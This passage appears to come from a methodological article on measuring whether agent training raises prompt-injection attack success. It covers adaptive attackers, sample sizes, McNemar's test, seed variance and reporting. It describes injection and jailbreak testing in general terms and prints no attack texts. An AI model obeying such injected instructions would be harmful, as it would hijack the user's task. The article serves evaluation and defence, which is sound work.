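A program can check whether the file exists at the end of a run. For the four tasks that use simulated services, Wang and colleagues tested their checks on scratch copies of those services to make sure each check detected the attacker's action and ignored the same action on a different target.

To measure the follow rate, researchers need to examine the agent's intermediate steps. They could count an injection as followed once the agent makes a tool call that serves only the attacker's goal. If a language model makes this judgment, it shouldn't be told which checkpoint it is judging, and one judge may not be enough. In *INFUSE*, a panel of three models from different developers agreed closely with human reviewers (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.53.

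Runs in which the agent fails should stay in the results. Wang and colleagues repeated a test when their equipment broke down, but they kept runs in which the agent did nothing or got stuck in a loop. The original GPT-OSS-20B failed in one of these ways in 45 of one set of 120 conversations. Its ASR was 1.7% over all conversations and 2.7% over those in which it had read the injection, and both figures are worth publishing.

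Their rule for extra tests was less even-handed, although they fixed it in advance. They tested a trained agent two more times if it obeyed slightly more injections than the original agent would have, but not if it obeyed slightly fewer.

### Two wordings for each attacker goal

Each attacker goal should be worded in two ways, one that fits the user's task and one that conflicts with it. If the task is to write a summary, the first might claim that the summary requires a log file, and the second might tell the agent to create the log file instead of the summary. Both ask for the same action, so a difference in ASR between them can't come from one action being harder. If training raises ASR by rewarding obedience, it should raise ASR more for the first wording.

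Testing more kinds of injection also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, an average of one would look significant even if training had no effect. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this across every comparison the researchers ran, including those they might otherwise have left out.

### Equal effort from the attacker

A fixed set of attack texts can give misleading results because training may change which wordings work. An agent might learn to ignore the wordings in the set but still obey many others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses and found that they looked stronger against fixed attacks than against attacks adapted to each defense.

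How researchers choose the injection texts can also bias the comparison. If they keep only injections that worked on the earlier checkpoint, some will have worked by luck or because they suited that checkpoint. The later checkpoint will then look more resistant even if a new attacker would find it just as easy to hijack. Researchers can avoid this by using a different model to choose the texts.

Adaptive attacks avoid the problem only if researchers attack every checkpoint with the same effort. The attacking model should start from the same state each time, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback. Researchers should then measure ASR on cases that weren't used in the search, and repeat the search, since the result of a single search may be due to luck. ASR after one attempt measures something different from ASR after a hundred, so researchers should state the number of attempts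 behind each result, as *AutoPI* (2026) recommends.

Equal effort against each checkpoint still doesn't guarantee equally strong attacks. Dhouib and colleagues tried to train an attacker against their hardened models, but it received no signal to learn from. They didn't count this as evidence of resistance, because the failure could have come from the search method. Trying the injections found against each checkpoint on all the others partly solves this problem. An injection that worked on the earlier checkpoint might also work on the later one, even if a new search there found nothing.

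Fixed texts are still useful because they allow a comparison on identical cases, so a good test would include both kinds of attack.

### How many trials?

Suppose ASR is *p*₁ at the earlier checkpoint and *p*₂ at the later one. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that they would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. They also usually test at the 5% level, so that they would report a difference only one time in twenty if there were none. The number of independent trials needed at each checkpoint is then about

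*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 trials per checkpoint. The next table applies it to several cases in which ASR doubles.

| ASR before | ASR after | Trials per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |

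The experiment therefore needs many more trials if the starting model is hardened. With only 40 trials per checkpoint, researchers could reliably detect a rise in attack success rate from 5% only if it reached about 27%.

### Testing both checkpoints on the same cases

The formula assumes that the two checkpoints face unrelated cases. If they face the same ones, researchers can use McNemar's test, which ignores every case with the same outcome at both checkpoints. Let *b* be the number of cases in which only the later checkpoint obeyed, and *c* the number in which only the earlier one did. The test statistic is

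(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With only a handful of switches, an exact version of the test is more reliable.

The number of cases needed depends on how many switch in each direction. In every row of the next table, ASR rises from 5% to 10%.

| Cases where only the later checkpoint obeys | Cases where only the earlier one obeys | Cases needed |
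|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | About 155 |
| 7% | 2% | About 280 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | About 440 |

In the last row, the two checkpoints' outcomes are unrelated, so testing both on the same cases doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Using the same cases helps most when the later checkpoint obeys nearly all the injected instructions that the earlier one obeyed.

In Wang and colleagues' run with a sudden jump, 19 documents switched to obedience and none switched back. If switches in both directions were equally likely, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 260,000. In *INFUSE*, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini attempted the same 90 cases in two harnesses, and attacks succeeded in 22.2% of cases in one and 17.8% in the other. The published test result implies that 13 attacks succeeded only in the first harness and 9 only in the second, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

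Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so some cases will switch outcomes even if the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation by comparing a model with itself. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no real change. A researcher who wants to claim that training did no harm could decide beforehand that a rise of less than 3 points is negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below 3 points. A statistically insignificant result doesn't support that claim, because the test may have been too small to detect a rise.

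### Why ten trials on one task don't count as ten tasks

Researchers could reach 430 trials by running 43 tasks ten times each, but those trials would not be independent. An agent that obeys an injection once will probably obey it again in the same task. If *m* is the number of trials per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same task, then *N* trials are worth about

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

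independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 430 trials are worth about 116, enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 16%. If the agent always does the same thing on a given task, they are worth 43.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that in a language model reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one calculated by assuming all questions were independent. The test was therefore about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. AgentDojo has a similar structure, since its 629 attack cases reuse 97 user tasks. McNemar's test also assumes independent cases, so researchers who reuse tasks should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

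Repeating each task still helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce that to 7.5 points, but under the same assumptions even unlimited answers would only reduce it to about 6.6. Adding more tasks would reduce it further.

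Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, just to get steadier results. An agent that normally obeys an injection 40% of the time might never obey it at temperature zero. The results would then be steady, but they would not show how often the agent obeys the injection in normal use.

### How much identical training runs differ

With enough independent cases, researchers can show that one checkpoint is easier to hijack than another. To attribute that difference to the training method, they must also show that it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Such runs differ because of their random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples, and because of small variations in how the hardware computes.

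In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to answer a harmful request. They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters each, using three seeds for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They put every model through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training twice, with a different seed each time, to produce 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

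| What differs between the two models | Correlation of their results across prompts | Best attack template stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed for the later training | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| The pretraining seed as well | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| The pretraining data as well | 0.779 | Not given |

Two models from the same pretraining run were therefore vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, while a new pretraining run changed which prompts worked almost as much as new data did. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, they still didn't get the same model, and the average correlation was only 0.844.

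The overall failure rate also varied between models. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the differences, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed for later training for 19%. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset. The standard error was 3.44 points with a single model and 1.99 with three pretraining runs.

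The correlation of 0.984 is encouraging for an experiment on agentic training. All the copies would start from one checkpoint, so they would probably tend to fail on similar cases, which makes testing them on the same cases more useful. But a result from one starting model might not hold for another, even one with the same pretraining data, so researchers should repeat the experiment with at least one other model.

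The study tested jailbreaks on small chat models and did not include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may make runs diverge more because the model learns from its own attempts, so an early difference between two runs also changes what they learn from later. In supervised fine-tuning, a new seed changes only the order of fixed examples. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three search agents with five seeds each. Accuracy varied slightly more across seeds for the two agents trained with reinforcement learning than for the one trained by imitation.

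### How many training runs?

Suppose that ASR varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that researchers train each of two methods four times. Ignoring sampling error within runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

5 × √(2/4) ≈ 3.5 points

Eight runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the difference must be about 2.45 standard errors, or 9 points, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were 9 points, the experiment would detect it about half the time.

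| Runs per method | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.7 points | 11.9 points |
| 8 | 5.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 16 | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |

A spread of 5 points is realistic for reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* calculates from its own measurements that it takes 16 runs per method to show a gain of 5 points and about 100 to show a gain of 2 points.

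ASR may vary even more than that. Across Wang and colleagues' three presentation orders, GPT-OSS-120B's average ASR had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that spread, four runs per method could establish a difference only if it were at least about 35 points, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take more than 60 runs per method. But three values give a poor estimate of the spread, and for Inkling-Small it was less than 2 points. A small pilot with the chosen model would therefore help researchers decide how many runs to do.

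More test cases can't replace these training runs. With an ASR of 10%, 430 independent trials give a sampling error of about 1.4 points per run. If the spread between runs is 5 points, the combined error is about 5.2 points. Using four times as many trials per run would reduce this only to about 5.1, so the money would be better spent on another training run.

An average can also be a poor summary if training usually has little effect but occasionally makes an agent much more likely to follow injected instructions. In Wang and colleagues' study, ASR rose by more than 10 points in 10 of 45 runs. If every run had that chance of a large rise, an experiment with four runs would have about a 37% chance of including no large rises, and one with ten runs would have about an 8% chance. Researchers should therefore report how many runs had a large rise as well as the average change.

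### What to publish

- Benign utility, follow rate, completion rate, ASR, authorized execution and direct ability for every training run, including runs that went badly
- The harness, prompts, step limit, thinking budget and temperature, and the share of trials that reached a limit
- The injections, where they appeared, and how the researchers chose them
- The attacker's model, feedback and number of attempts for each checkpoint
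- The outcome of every case at every checkpoint, labeled by task so that others can account for repeated tasks
- The number of training runs and starting models, and the spread between runs
- The planned comparisons, the rules for repeating or excluding trials, and the largest difference that would count as no real change, all fixed before testing began
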